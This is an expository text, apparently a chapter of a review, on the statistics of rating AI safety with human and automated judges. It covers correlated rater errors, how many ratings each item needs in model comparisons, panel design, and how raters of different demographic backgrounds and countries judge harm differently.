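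The raters' term also limits statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference. If one of the two samples stays small, enlarging the other may not be enough to detect a difference, although many researchers assume that enough data eventually will. Westfall, Kenny and Judd showed this for crossed designs in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments in which samples of participants* (2014). In the 2017 review, they plot the power to detect a medium-sized effect with 8 or 32 stimuli, and it can level off well below 100% even with thousands of participants. By the same logic, a panel of three can miss a modest difference between models no matter how many responses it reads. The researchers' rule of thumb is to enlarge the smaller sample, unless the larger one varies much more.

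Having the same raters judge both models can also cause problems. Judd and colleagues warn that one condition may affect responses to the next, and that participants may guess the purpose of the study. These risks are usually worth accepting, because if different raters judged each model, differences in their strictness would affect the comparison.

### The effective number of raters

So far, each rater's mistakes have been independent of the others'. Suppose now that each item has a correct label and that raters tend to go wrong on the same items. Let r be the correlation between two raters' errors. If one rater's error has variance v, the average error of K independent raters has variance v/K. Correlation adds a covariance of r × v for every pair of raters, and the variance becomes

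(v/K) × (1 + (K − 1) × r)

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the same formula for the votes of language models, and notes that the variance never falls to zero. As K grows, it approaches r × v. One can therefore ask how many independent raters would produce the same variance:

effective number = K / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

The survey statistician Leslie Kish used this correction for samples in which people from the same cluster resemble each other. At r = 0.2, three raters are equivalent to 2.1 independent ones, ten to 3.6, thirty to 4.4 and a hundred to 4.8. The equivalent number never exceeds 1/r, which is five here. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, reached the same kind of result for any set of sources whose errors are related.

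Measuring r requires correct labels, and the best measurements come from panels of automated judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven companies on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority of 100 human labels for each pair served as the correct answer. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

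Kohli also estimates that ten human raters are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on these tasks, which corresponds to an r of about 0.08 to 0.16. Real panels are probably less independent than this. Kohli drew ten labels at random from the 100 for each item, so no rater's habits could carry over from one item to the next, and the correlation comes only from some items being harder than others. The same 100 people also defined the correct answer, so a mistake that most of them made would not count as an error. The estimate therefore gives little idea of r for three colleagues from one laboratory.

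*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten automated judges choosing the better of two responses, which means they provided as much information as about 3.5 independent judges. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the same judges were equivalent to 2.9. To measure the effect of ignoring this correlation, the researchers repeatedly drew 100 pairs of responses from one category and tested whether the judges significantly favoured the better responses. Counting all 1,000 votes as independent gave a significant result in 79% of samples, compared with 52% when each pair was counted once. In maths, the two tests almost always agreed.

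The judges shared errors even when they were accurate. Three leading models from different companies were right on 91% to 93% of pairs in a general test set, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Human experts who trained in the same place could plausibly show the same pattern, but this study can't establish that.

Hossain and colleagues stress that the effective number of judges does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be, and that 3.5 independent judges could not simply replace the ten. The effective number also depends on an average correlation, which can hide errors shared by only some of the judges. When a few judges had a blind spot that the others lacked, the average correlation could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable.

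The political scientist Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that Condorcet's optimistic conclusion about majority votes can still hold when votes are correlated, if the average correlation is low enough. A fixed correlation of 0.2 does not meet that condition as the panel keeps growing, because the shared part of the error never averages out.

### Why agreement can't reveal a shared error

The Spearman-Brown formula and the effective number both contain the expression 1 + (K − 1) times a correlation. Spearman-Brown treats everything that raters have in common as information about the items, whereas the effective number treats what their errors have in common as a loss. Shared information can't be separated from shared error using the ratings alone.

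In the earlier example, where a single rater has a reliability of 0.3, suppose that only 0.2 of the variance reflects how harmful the items really are, and that 0.1 reflects a misjudgement that everyone in the pool shares and that is unrelated to the true harm. The other 0.7 is individual, as before. Any two raters still correlate at 0.3, and the average of twenty still has a reliability of 0.90. But that average now has a correlation of only 0.77 with the true harm, compared with 0.95 if there were no shared error. Adding more raters from the pool could not raise it above 0.82. Researchers would see the same agreement statistics with or without the shared error.

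Raters can share errors without talking to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against assuming that votes are statistically independent just because voters do not influence one another. Shared evidence, concepts and methods can lead voters to the same errors, and so can noise or heat in a room. Three doctoral students who work alone have still read the same guideline and probably many of the same papers. According to *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025), the independence assumption requires that the errors of people who label texts come from pure mistakes or inattention, and not from biases related to what the texts contain. A rater who underestimates the danger of every medicine violates this assumption.

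Sometimes the item being rated misleads people. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that jurors and many expert panels rely on a single body of evidence, so their votes are not independent even given the truth. If a response recommends a dose that looks ordinary but is dangerous, a hundred raters without medical training can all be misled by the same text.

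When most of the pool is wrong about an item, Condorcet's theorem works in reverse, and a larger panel is more likely to give the wrong label. Suppose a response is harmful, but 60% of a laboratory's staff consider it harmless. A majority vote of three randomly chosen staff members will give the wrong label 65% of the time, and a vote of 101 will do so 98% of the time.

A homogeneous panel can appear more precise than a diverse one. Judd and colleagues note that choosing similar participants reduces the variance between them and so increases statistical power, but limits the population to which the results apply. Suppose the rater variance is 0.003 among the laboratory's staff, a tenth of its value in the wider population. Three staff members judging 500 items would then have a standard error of 0.035, about the same as thirty people from the wider population. That standard error doesn't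 include the systematic error, which is the gap between the average opinion in the laboratory and the average among the model's users.

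## How many ratings per item does a model comparison need?

Researchers need to know how much items and raters vary to use the variance formulas, but they have to choose N and K before they collect any ratings. Trying every plausible combination on real people would cost far too much, so a group at the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google Research has simulated the trials. They ask whether a fixed budget of N × K ratings is better spent on many items with few ratings each or on few items with many ratings each.

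### How the simulations work

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, started from real datasets in which several people had rated each item, and invented two models to go with them. Model A's ratings follow the same distribution as people's. Model B's do too, but with some error added, so A is better by construction. The researchers then look for the N and K at which a statistical test separates the two. One round goes as follows:

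1. Draw N items, each with its own spread of opinion, modelled on the real data.
2. For each item, draw K human ratings as the reference.
3. Draw K ratings for model A from the same spread of opinion.
4. Draw K ratings for model B after adding a controlled amount of error, ε.
5. Score each model by how closely it matches the reference, and take the difference.

After thousands of such rounds, the researchers run thousands more in which they randomly mix the ratings of A and B, so that neither model is better. The p-value is the share of these mixed rounds with a difference at least as large as that in a round where A is better. By convention, a difference is significant if p is below 0.05.

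The models in these simulations produce ratings rather than chatbot responses, so the results apply most directly to comparing how well two automated judges or two safety classifiers reproduce human ratings. For chatbots, Homan and colleagues suggest dropping the reference and simulating people's ratings of each chatbot's responses, but they don't report budgets for that case.

### Why five or ten ratings can be too few

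Homan and colleagues used six datasets of offensive or abusive language and one of Amazon reviews. They made model B worse by moving its average rating for each item up or down by a random amount up to ε. Their main score was the mean absolute error, which is the distance between the model's and people's average ratings of an item, averaged over all items. The table shows the smallest budget of ratings that gave a significant difference on this score.

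| Dataset | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (Stanford) | 500 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Hate speech, social media comments | 200 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Amazon reviews | 1,000 | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| Abuse of chatbots | 2,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Offensive tweets | 2,500 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Misogyny in Arabic tweets | 4,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Hate speech about Brexit | 10,000 | 100,000 | not reached |

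With ε at 0.1, 100 ratings per item gave the lowest p-value on every dataset except the social media comments, where ten ratings did. Homan and colleagues conclude that even five to ten ratings per item are too few for many common metrics. Most of the real datasets have between three and six ratings per item. The Brexit dataset has six ratings for each of 1,120 tweets, a total of 6,720, which is fewer than the 10,000 needed to detect even the largest error in the table.

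The absolute value in the score explains why extra ratings help so much. Suppose that human and model ratings of an item all have a standard deviation of one point, that model A's average matches the human average, and that model B's is off by 0.3 points. If the ratings are normally distributed and we take one from a person and one from each model, A's will be 1.13 points from the human rating on average and B's will be 1.15, so random variation hides most of B's error. If we instead compare averages of 100 ratings, the distances are 0.11 and 0.30. The gap between the models is then more than seven times as large, which is enough to make up for having a hundredth as many items.

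Another score counts the items on which A comes closer than B to the human average. Homan and colleagues argue that this score benefits more from extra items, because a small change in either model's distance from that average usually doesn't change which model is closer. Their results on real data only partly support this, since 100 ratings per item still gave the lowest p-value for this score on six of the seven datasets when ε was 0.1.

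In every row of the table, halving ε at least quadrupled the budget. Statisticians would expect roughly this, because the number of ratings needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a convenient rule for studies in which people choose the better of two responses. If people prefer one model with probability 0.5 + δ, the number of judgements needed is about

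n = 2.63/δ²

The constant is (1.96 + 1.28)² × 0.25, where 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, 1.28 to a 90% chance of detecting the difference, and 0.25 is the variance of an even choice between two options. None of the papers in Mei and colleagues' audit had used this kind of calculation, called a power analysis, to choose a sample size. Lee recommends estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements. If 56% of 50 pilot judgements favour the new model, δ is 0.06 and the full study needs about 731 judgements. That number is only a rough guide, because a pilot of 50 has a standard error of seven percentage points, which is larger than the six-point difference it is meant to measure.

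The rule also assumes independent judgements and leaves out ties, so it gives a best case. Lee found that many evaluations that fail to show a difference between models are too small to detect one. A paper reporting such an evaluation should call the comparison underpowered instead of treating the models as equal.

### A thousand ratings can be enough for some metrics

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) extended the simulation to categorical ratings, such as "safe", "unsafe" and "unsure". They made model B worse by mixing a share ε of random noise into each item's distribution of ratings. They tested total budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 ratings per item.

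Two of their metrics behave very differently. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's most common label matches people's. Total variation compares the full proportions. If 70% of people's ratings and 60% of a model's ratings are "harmful", the two differ by ten percentage points on "harmful" and ten on "harmless". The table gives the smallest significant budget at ε = 0.3 and the K that worked best with it.

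| Dataset | Accuracy: ratings | Accuracy: K | Total variation: ratings | Total variation: K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code (offensiveness, 21 countries) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, 5 labels | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, 12 labels | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

Pandita and colleagues emphasise that 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on every dataset for at least one metric, almost always with more than 10 ratings per item. This holds for total variation, but for accuracy, one or two ratings per item were best on four of the five datasets.

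Suppose 70% of people would call a response harmful, and model A calls it harmful 70% of the time and model B 60%. With one rating each, A matches the human label 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time and B 54%. With 101 ratings each, the majority label is "harmful" almost every time for people and for A, and about 98% of the time for B. The difference in accuracy shrinks from four points to two, and the same budget covers only about a hundredth as many items. Total variation still reflects the ten-point difference, and 101 ratings measure it much better than one does.

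The simulations of the toxic comments show the same pattern. With 2,500 items rated once each, the better model scored higher on accuracy in 86% of runs. This fell to 65% with 250 items rated ten times each, and to 23% with ten items rated 250 times each, presumably because the models often tied. On total variation, the better model won 86% of runs with one rating per item, 77% with ten, and 87% with 250. Results on this metric were worst with five to 25 ratings per item, close to the number researchers usually collect.

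The best K also depends on whether researchers want a low p-value or a narrow confidence interval. For total variation on DICES with 500 ratings, K = 80 gave the lowest p-value, but K = 7 gave the narrowest confidence interval. At 80 ratings per item, 500 ratings cover only six conversations. For the tweets with 12 labels, K = 240 allows only one tweet. A single tweet can be enough in a simulation that adds the same share of noise to every item, but a real safety classifier might fail only on questions about drugs.

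Korn and Welty (2026) presented the results to a wider audience in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a post on Google's research blog. They write that one, three or five raters per item are often insufficient and that reliable results often need more than ten. But they add that, as in the table, extra items help more for measuring accuracy, while extra raters help more for measuring the range of opinion. They compare the choice to reviewing a restaurant by having either 1,000 people try one meal each or 20 people all try the same 50 meals. The simulation can't measure what is lost by using fewer people, because it doesn't model individual raters and treats every rating as an independent opinion.

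### Keeping track of the raters

Pandita and colleagues removed this assumption in their study of May 2026. They stopped fitting distributions and used the bootstrap, which imitates a new sample by drawing from the real data with replacement, so that the same item or person can come up more than once. They compared three ways of drawing:

- *Shared panel.* Draw N items. Draw K raters, once. Use these raters' judgements on all N items. This requires a crossed design, such as DICES.
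- *Separate raters for each item.* Draw N items. For each one, draw K raters afresh from the people who judged it. This ignores whether the same person judged other items.
- *Batches.* Draw enough batches of items to make up N. Within each batch, draw items, then draw K raters from the people who judged that batch, and use them for all of its items. This suits the toxic comments.

Model A is a new draw of raters for the same items, and model B is another such draw in which the researchers randomly change a fraction ε of the ratings.

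Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla have each judged 500 items and Anna is much stricter than the others. If the simulation draws one panel of three for all the items, one draw in 27 picks Anna three times, and the whole simulated study is then as strict as she is. If it draws raters separately for each item, it makes 1,500 draws, and Anna nearly always supplies between about 31% and 36% of the ratings. Her strictness averages out, as if the study had used 1,500 different people. The simulated results then vary too little from round to round, so the rounds with a real difference overlap less with the mixed ones and the p-value comes out too low.

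On DICES with 5,000 ratings and ε = 0.3, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 with separate raters and 0.045 with a shared panel, so the second result was barely significant. With a smaller error (ε = 0.2), 25,000 ratings were enough when the simulation ignored rater identity, but 50,000 were too few with a shared panel. Mean absolute error needed far fewer ratings, though a shared panel still raised the number needed from 1,000 to 2,500.

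On the toxic comments, keeping raters together in batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result on accuracy from 500 to 2,500. Because the researchers tested only a few budgets, the true threshold could have been anywhere between 250 and 500 ratings when raters were not kept together, and between 1,000 and 2,500 when they were. The true increase therefore lies between twofold and tenfold.

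These figures may be too pessimistic for a study in which the same people judge both models. The simulation appears to draw separate raters for models A and B, so one model can score worse just because its raters were stricter. When the same people judge both models, each rater's general strictness cancels out in the comparison.

### The case for one rating per item

In translation research, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) recommend a single rating per item in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, so that the budget covers as many items as possible. This seems to contradict all of the above.

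The researchers had professional translators mark errors in translations of 181 documents, produced by 15 systems for German and 13 for Chinese. Three raters, from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese, judged each translation. The researchers then simulated many small studies by repeatedly selecting some of these ratings, and checked whether pairs of studies agreed. They counted a pair as stable only if every significant difference between systems in one study went in the same direction in the other. For the same total number of ratings, studies with one rating per document were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on half as many documents.

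The choice of metric explains most of the conflict. Riley and colleagues ranked systems by their mean score. In the formula for the variance of a mean, the residual term depends only on the total number of ratings, and the item term shrinks as the number of items grows. If the number of raters stays the same, spreading a fixed total of ratings over more items can therefore only help. Mean absolute error and total variation are different because they are calculated from a separate distance for each item, and random error in an item's ratings makes every distance larger instead of averaging out.

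The number of ratings needed also depends on the task. On the job tweets, even accuracy needed 100 ratings per item, probably because a few ratings often fail to identify the most common of 12 possible labels. Subjectivity seems to matter less than one might expect. DICES is about as subjective as safety data gets, and a single rating per conversation was still best for accuracy in *Forest vs Tree*. If people differ greatly in strictness, a study needs more people, but they don't have to judge the same items.

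Work outside safety supports this reading. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which covers three datasets of emotion labels, a second extra vote on an item gave only 32% to 38% as much information about the rest of the panel's votes as the first extra vote. When the aim was broad coverage, spreading the budget evenly over items did better at all 15 budgets tested, and significantly better at 14. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, cite a theoretical result by Dorner and Hardt that supports the same conclusion for some two-way comparisons when the budget is large enough.

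Riley and colleagues also tested ways of assigning translations to raters. Giving one rater all the systems' translations of a document made the rankings much more stable than assigning translations at random, and roughly doubled stability for German. The rater's strictness cancels out, as it does when Anna judges both chatbots. Adjusting each rater's scores to the same mean and spread also helped, mostly in studies that had assigned the work badly. A safety study could use this adjustment to rank models, but not to report how often a model is harmful, because it removes each rater's average score.

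The raters were experts who did this work regularly, so the results may not carry over to other raters. With three ratings per item, the researchers could not test larger values of K. They measured whether a ranking would repeat, but a repeatable ranking can still be wrong.

### How far to trust the budgets

The numbers depend heavily on how the researchers built the simulations. For accuracy on DICES with ε at 0.3, *Forest vs Tree* gives a budget of 1,000 ratings with one per item. The later study gives 5,000 with 40 per item, even when it ignores rater identity. Both studies use the same dataset and metric, but ε is the share of noise in each item's opinions in one and the share of changed ratings in the other. A researcher planning a study can't look up a real model's ε in either sense.

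Real models' errors also follow patterns. A new safety classifier might be worse only on medical questions, whereas the simulated model B makes random errors on everything. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one kind of noise in *Forest vs Tree* and did not collect new ratings to check their predictions, because their laboratory couldn't afford to.

Few datasets have enough ratings for this kind of study, so researchers reuse the same ones. Both studies by Pandita and colleagues use DICES and the Stanford comments, and the study by Homan and colleagues also uses the Stanford comments. Drawing with replacement repeats existing ratings but can't add people or items. DICES has 350 × 123 = 43,050 ratings for each question, so a simulated budget of 50,000 is larger than the dataset. At one rating per item, that budget uses each conversation about 143 times. When the researchers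 cut DICES to five raters and then drew 100 ratings per item, each person's rating was used about 20 times per item. The simulations show the effect of more ratings from the same sources, but they can't include reactions that a new rater might have and none of the 123 had.

The general direction of these findings is more dependable than the specific rating budgets. Adding items is more useful when models are compared on means or majority labels, while adding ratings per item is more useful when the comparison measures the whole spread of opinion. Any design looks better than it is if the analysis ignores who gave the ratings.

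### Two ways to spend 1,000 ratings

Suppose a team can pay 50 people to give 20 ratings each and wants to know which of two chatbots gives fewer harmful responses. Each person could rate both chatbots' responses to their own set of ten prompts, which would cover 500 prompts with one rater each.

The table compares this plan with others that cost about the same. It uses the formula for the variance of a difference, with invented variances of 0.10 for items' changes, 0.01 for raters' changes and 0.20 for the residual.

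| Design | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| 500 prompts, each judged by one of 50 raters | 2.8 points |
| 50 prompts, each judged by 10 of 50 raters | 5.1 points |
| 500 prompts, each judged by one of 3 raters | 6.3 points |
| 167 prompts, each judged by the same 3 raters | 6.6 points |

Even the best of these designs needs a true difference of about nine points for a 90% chance of detecting it. Its main drawback is that no two raters judge the same response, so the team can't calculate agreement. The team could fix this with a small change, by giving 400 prompts to one rater each and 50 prompts to two raters each.

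If the team instead wants to know how divided people are about particular responses, or whether an automated judge reproduces that division, all 50 people should judge the same 20 responses. When 30% of the population finds a response harmful, a sample of 50 has a standard error of 6.5 points, so the team would usually see a figure between 17% and 43%. With three raters, the standard error would be 26 points and the result could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

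A team that needs less detail could use fewer ratings per item. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained models to predict how people's labels are distributed on a language task. The models achieved most of the possible improvement in matching the proportions of each label with about ten ratings per item, but needed 20 to 50 to learn which items people disagree about. Kohli expects these numbers to differ on other tasks.

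Twenty responses are too few to estimate how often a chatbot is harmful. The team should choose them deliberately, for example to test an unclear part of the policy, and limit its conclusions to similar cases.

### Dropping one rater at a time

With any design, researchers can check afterwards whether the result depends on one rater. They recalculate the difference between the models several times, leaving out a different rater's judgements each time until they have done this for every rater. The check requires only a record of who gave each rating.

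In the earlier comparison of an old and a new model, the changes were −10 points each for Anna and Ben and +5 for Carla, an average of −5. Without Carla the average is −10, and without Anna or Ben it is −2.5. The new model looks safer in every case, but the size of the improvement varies fourfold.

The same results give a standard error, by a method called the jackknife. If dᵢ is the difference without rater i and d̄ is the average of these differences, then

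standard error = √((R − 1)/R × Σ(dᵢ − d̄)²)

Here this is √(2/3 × (2.5² + 2.5² + 5²)) = 5 points, the same as before and as large as the improvement itself.

Large datasets also need checks on whether a few judgements decide the result. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the most influential judgements on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models' answers, and found that removing 0.003% of all the judgements could change which model ranked first. With 50 raters, removing one at random will seldom matter much, so removing everyone from the same workplace or country at once is more informative.

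## Do people of different backgrounds judge harm differently?

Raters from different backgrounds differ, on average, in how much harm they see in the same material. The differences tend to be small across a whole dataset but can be large on a single item, and some reverse direction between studies. Much of the evidence comes from DICES, the dataset of chatbot conversations that also supplied ratings for the simulations.

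### How DICES was built

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) drew two samples from about 8,000 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each conversation had at most five turns, and raters judged the chatbot's last reply.

For the smaller sample, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations. The researchers aimed for equal numbers in 12 groups, which combined three age groups with four ethnic groups. They then removed 19 people whose work looked careless, for example because they rushed or gave every conversation the same label. Of the remaining 104, 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Nearly half (49) belonged to Generation Z, the youngest group, so the panel was less balanced by age than planned.

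The quality checks also changed the panel's composition. Fourteen of the 19 people removed were men. The checks removed six of the 29 Black raters but none of the 22 Latino raters. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), which analyses the same data, reports that one warning sign was disagreeing with other raters unusually often. The team inspected each flagged rater's answers by hand before removing anyone, but the criterion is still risky in a study of disagreement, because a sincere minority opinion can look like carelessness.

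The larger sample has 990 conversations and 173 raters, 93 in India and 80 in the United States. Each rater judged only some of the conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings.

DICES raters answered 16 detailed questions about each conversation in the smaller sample and 24 in the larger one. The questions covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political views and breaches of policy. A rater's overall rating was "unsafe" if any answer was "yes", and "unsure" if there was no "yes" but at least one "unsure". "Unsafe" is therefore broader than "harmful", since a conversation can be rated unsafe just for promoting a brand. In the smaller sample, just over 60% of ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

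Google's own safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of them. The experts labelled 30% of the conversations unsafe when the crowd labelled them safe, and the reverse happened on 4%. These experts share a professional background, and a panel of them would have reported far more unsafe conversations than a panel of the public.

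### One conversation, two panels

In one DICES conversation, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree". The chatbot replies cheerfully that it will be there when the user gets back. Most lynching victims in American history were Black people killed by white mobs. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. Among White raters, 36% (9 of 25) called it unsafe, compared with 70% of Black raters (16 of 23).

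Suppose a study draws three raters at random from one of these groups and counts "unsure" as not unsafe. If a share p of the group says "unsafe", the chance of an unsafe majority is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

In a panel of three White raters, the chance that a majority judges the conversation unsafe is about 30% (0.047 for all three plus 0.249 for exactly two). For three Black raters, it is about 78% (0.343 + 0.441). The two panels would therefore usually label the same conversation differently. Larger panels would disagree even more often. With 101 raters from each group, the chance of a majority judging it unsafe would be well under 1% for the White panel and over 99.9% for the Black panel.

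These calculations treat 36% and 70% as exact, but both figures come from small groups. The 34-point gap has a standard error of about 14 points, so the real gap could be below 10 points or as large as 60. Homan and colleagues also chose this conversation as an illustration, so the gap is probably wider here than on a typical item.

### The bias of an unbalanced panel

A panel's average depends on how many raters come from each group. Let s be a group's share of the panel, t its share of the target population, and m the average rating its members would give. The panel's expected average is the sum of s × m over all groups, and the population's average is the sum of t × m. The difference between them is the bias:

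bias = Σ (s − t) × m

If a target population were half White and half Black and reacted to the lynching conversation as the DICES raters did, 53% of it would call the conversation unsafe. A panel that was 80% White would have a bias of (0.8 − 0.5) × 0.36 + (0.2 − 0.5) × 0.70 = −0.10. On average, 43% of such a panel would call the conversation unsafe, a minority instead of a majority.

The formula does not include the number of raters. The table shows the two kinds of error as the panel grows but stays 80% White. The last column combines them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

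| Raters | Bias | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 points | 15 points | 18 points |
| 100 | −10 points | 5 points | 11 points |
| 1,000 | −10 points | 1.5 points | 10 points |

Beyond the first hundred raters, more people from the same mix bring almost no improvement.

The bias is much smaller when groups give similar ratings. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, report average harm ratings from 637 people who judged 1,000 AI-generated images on a scale from 0 to 4. Men averaged 0.85 and women 1.08. If a target population is half women, a panel with 80% men would rate harm 0.07 points too low (0.3 × (0.85 − 1.08) = −0.07). White raters averaged 0.77, and the average over the study's five ethnic groups was 0.96, so an all-White panel would rate harm 0.19 points too low for a population with equal shares of all five.

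When a panel compares two models, m is each group's average change in score from one model to the other. If White and Black raters both find the new model ten points safer, the panel's racial mix doesn't affect the result. If White raters see an improvement of two points and Black raters see one of ten, a panel that is 80% White and 20% Black will report an improvement of 3.6 points, while an evenly split panel will report six.

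The formula also assumes that the raters from each group are typical of it. Three White doctoral students may judge drugs or insults differently from most White people. Matching the panel's ethnic shares to the population's would not correct for any such difference.

### What the multilevel analysis separates

Raters in the larger DICES sample judged different conversations, so a group may have called more of them unsafe because it was stricter or because it happened to get worse ones. To separate these explanations, Homan and colleagues fitted a Bayesian multilevel model to 101,286 ratings from both samples, by 252 people on 1,340 conversations. In simplified form, the model is:

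tendency to say "unsafe" = baseline + effects of background + the rater's own strictness + how unsafe the conversation seems to everyone

Background here means ethnicity, gender, age and education. The multilevel model, also called a mixed model, treats both raters and conversations as random factors. Another version includes interactions, which let the effect of ethnicity depend on the other traits. The analysis is Bayesian, so it starts from rough prior assumptions and produces a range of plausible values for each effect. Given the data and those assumptions, the true value has a 95% chance of lying in the 95% credible interval.

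Homan and colleagues report the effects as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and here a ratio above 1 means more ratings toward "unsafe".

| Effect | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| *Without interactions* | | |
| South Asian compared with White | 3.08 | 2.17 to 4.39 |
| East Asian compared with White | 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.77 |
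| Black compared with White | 1.14 | 0.78 to 1.70 |
| Women compared with men | 1.25 | 0.98 to 1.59 |
| *Interactions* | | |
| Extra effect for East Asian women | 0.47 | 0.23 to 0.93 |
| Extra effect for South Asian women | 1.56 | 0.87 to 2.83 |
| Extra effect of severity for Indigenous raters | 1.25 | 1.03 to 1.53 |
| Extra effect of low education for Indigenous raters | 3.12 | 0.79 to 15.71 |

Black and White raters did not clearly differ overall, but they differed widely on the lynching conversation. A group can react strongly to particular content without being stricter in general. Age differences also depended on the content. Younger raters called more conversations unsafe overall, but 67% of the oldest group called the lynching conversation unsafe, compared with 55% of Generation Z.

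Homan and colleagues conclude that ethnicity matters mainly in combination with other traits, but their figures only partly support this. In the model with interactions, an ethnic group's main coefficient describes one reference case, such as college-educated men in the first round of data collection, so a small coefficient doesn't rule out an overall difference. The simpler model shows large overall differences for South Asian and East Asian raters. However, neither model includes country, and many of the 46 South Asian raters presumably lived in India. The odds ratio of three for South Asian raters may therefore reflect differences between countries, or between the two pools of contractors.

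The interactions are less certain than the paper suggests when it calls several of them "strong". The interval for East Asian women excludes 1, but the one for South Asian women doesn't. South Asian raters also reacted more strongly than White raters to the third round of data collection (3.31, interval 1.74 to 6.39). The team suspected this was because that round had more severe conversations. When they put the experts' severity ratings into the model instead, the extra effect for South Asian raters almost disappeared (1.09, interval 0.96 to 1.24). The third round also used different raters, which may be the real explanation.

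The results for Indigenous raters rest on ten people. The model estimates that their chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, while White raters' chance rose by 11 percentage points. The education result splits the ten by schooling, leaving only a handful at each level, and its interval runs from somewhat lower odds to nearly 16 times higher odds. The ten also came from groups as different as Alaska Natives, Pacific Islanders and Indigenous Mexicans. Because the full model estimates more than 70 effects, a few would probably look large by chance. These results are a reason to recruit more Indigenous raters, but they can't show how Indigenous people in general judge chatbots.

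### Offensive comments in the United States

Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, recruited a sample that matched the US population by sex, age and race. In one part of their POPQUORN dataset, 262 people gave 13,036 ratings, from 1 to 5, of how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were. A regression compared ratings of the same comments while holding the raters' other traits constant. Black raters scored comments about 0.29 points higher than White raters, and people aged 60 to 64 scored them 0.31 points higher than the youngest raters. Men and women differed by only 0.02 points, and education made no significant difference.

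The regression has a term for each comment but none for each rater. It therefore treats the 50 or so ratings from one person as independent, which makes the reported p-values too low. This matters most for small groups, where a few unusual raters can produce a difference that looks statistically significant.

Pei and Jurgens also compared their ratings with the comments' existing scores. The correlation was 0.66 for White raters' averages and about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters' averages, so they infer that the original raters were mostly White. But the number of raters could explain this gap without any difference in opinion. In a sample that mirrors the US population, a comment with nine ratings would have about six from White people and one from a Black person. Agreement between raters was low (alpha 0.29), and by the Spearman-Brown formula, going from six raters to one would by itself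 reduce a correlation of 0.66 to about 0.42.

### Differences between countries

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) is the widest comparison of countries. The researchers recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries and grouped them into eight regions. Each person rated the offensiveness of 40 English-language social media comments from a set of 4,554, and every comment had at least three raters from each region.

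For each region, the researchers divided the agreement among its own raters by their agreement with raters elsewhere. The ratio ranged from 1.00 for China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam to 1.36 for Ghana and Nigeria, and was 1.31 for North America. Raters in some regions therefore agreed more with each other than with outsiders, but both kinds of agreement were very low, with coefficients of 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and 0.09 to 0.11 across them. Raters in China, Brazil and Egypt gave labels that differed significantly from those of other countries, so a region's average can also hide differences between neighbours.

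Davani and colleagues list comments on which the regions' majorities split evenly. One, about abortion, same-sex marriage and God's law, was offensive to most raters in the Arab countries, the Indian cultural sphere, Latin America and North America, but not in the other four regions. Such examples are weak evidence of cultural difference, because a region's majority could come from a panel of only three people. If exactly half the people in every region found a comment offensive, panels of three would still produce a four-to-four split 27% of the time. The pattern by topic is more convincing, with regions disagreeing most about comments that mentioned a religion, a gender or a sexual orientation.

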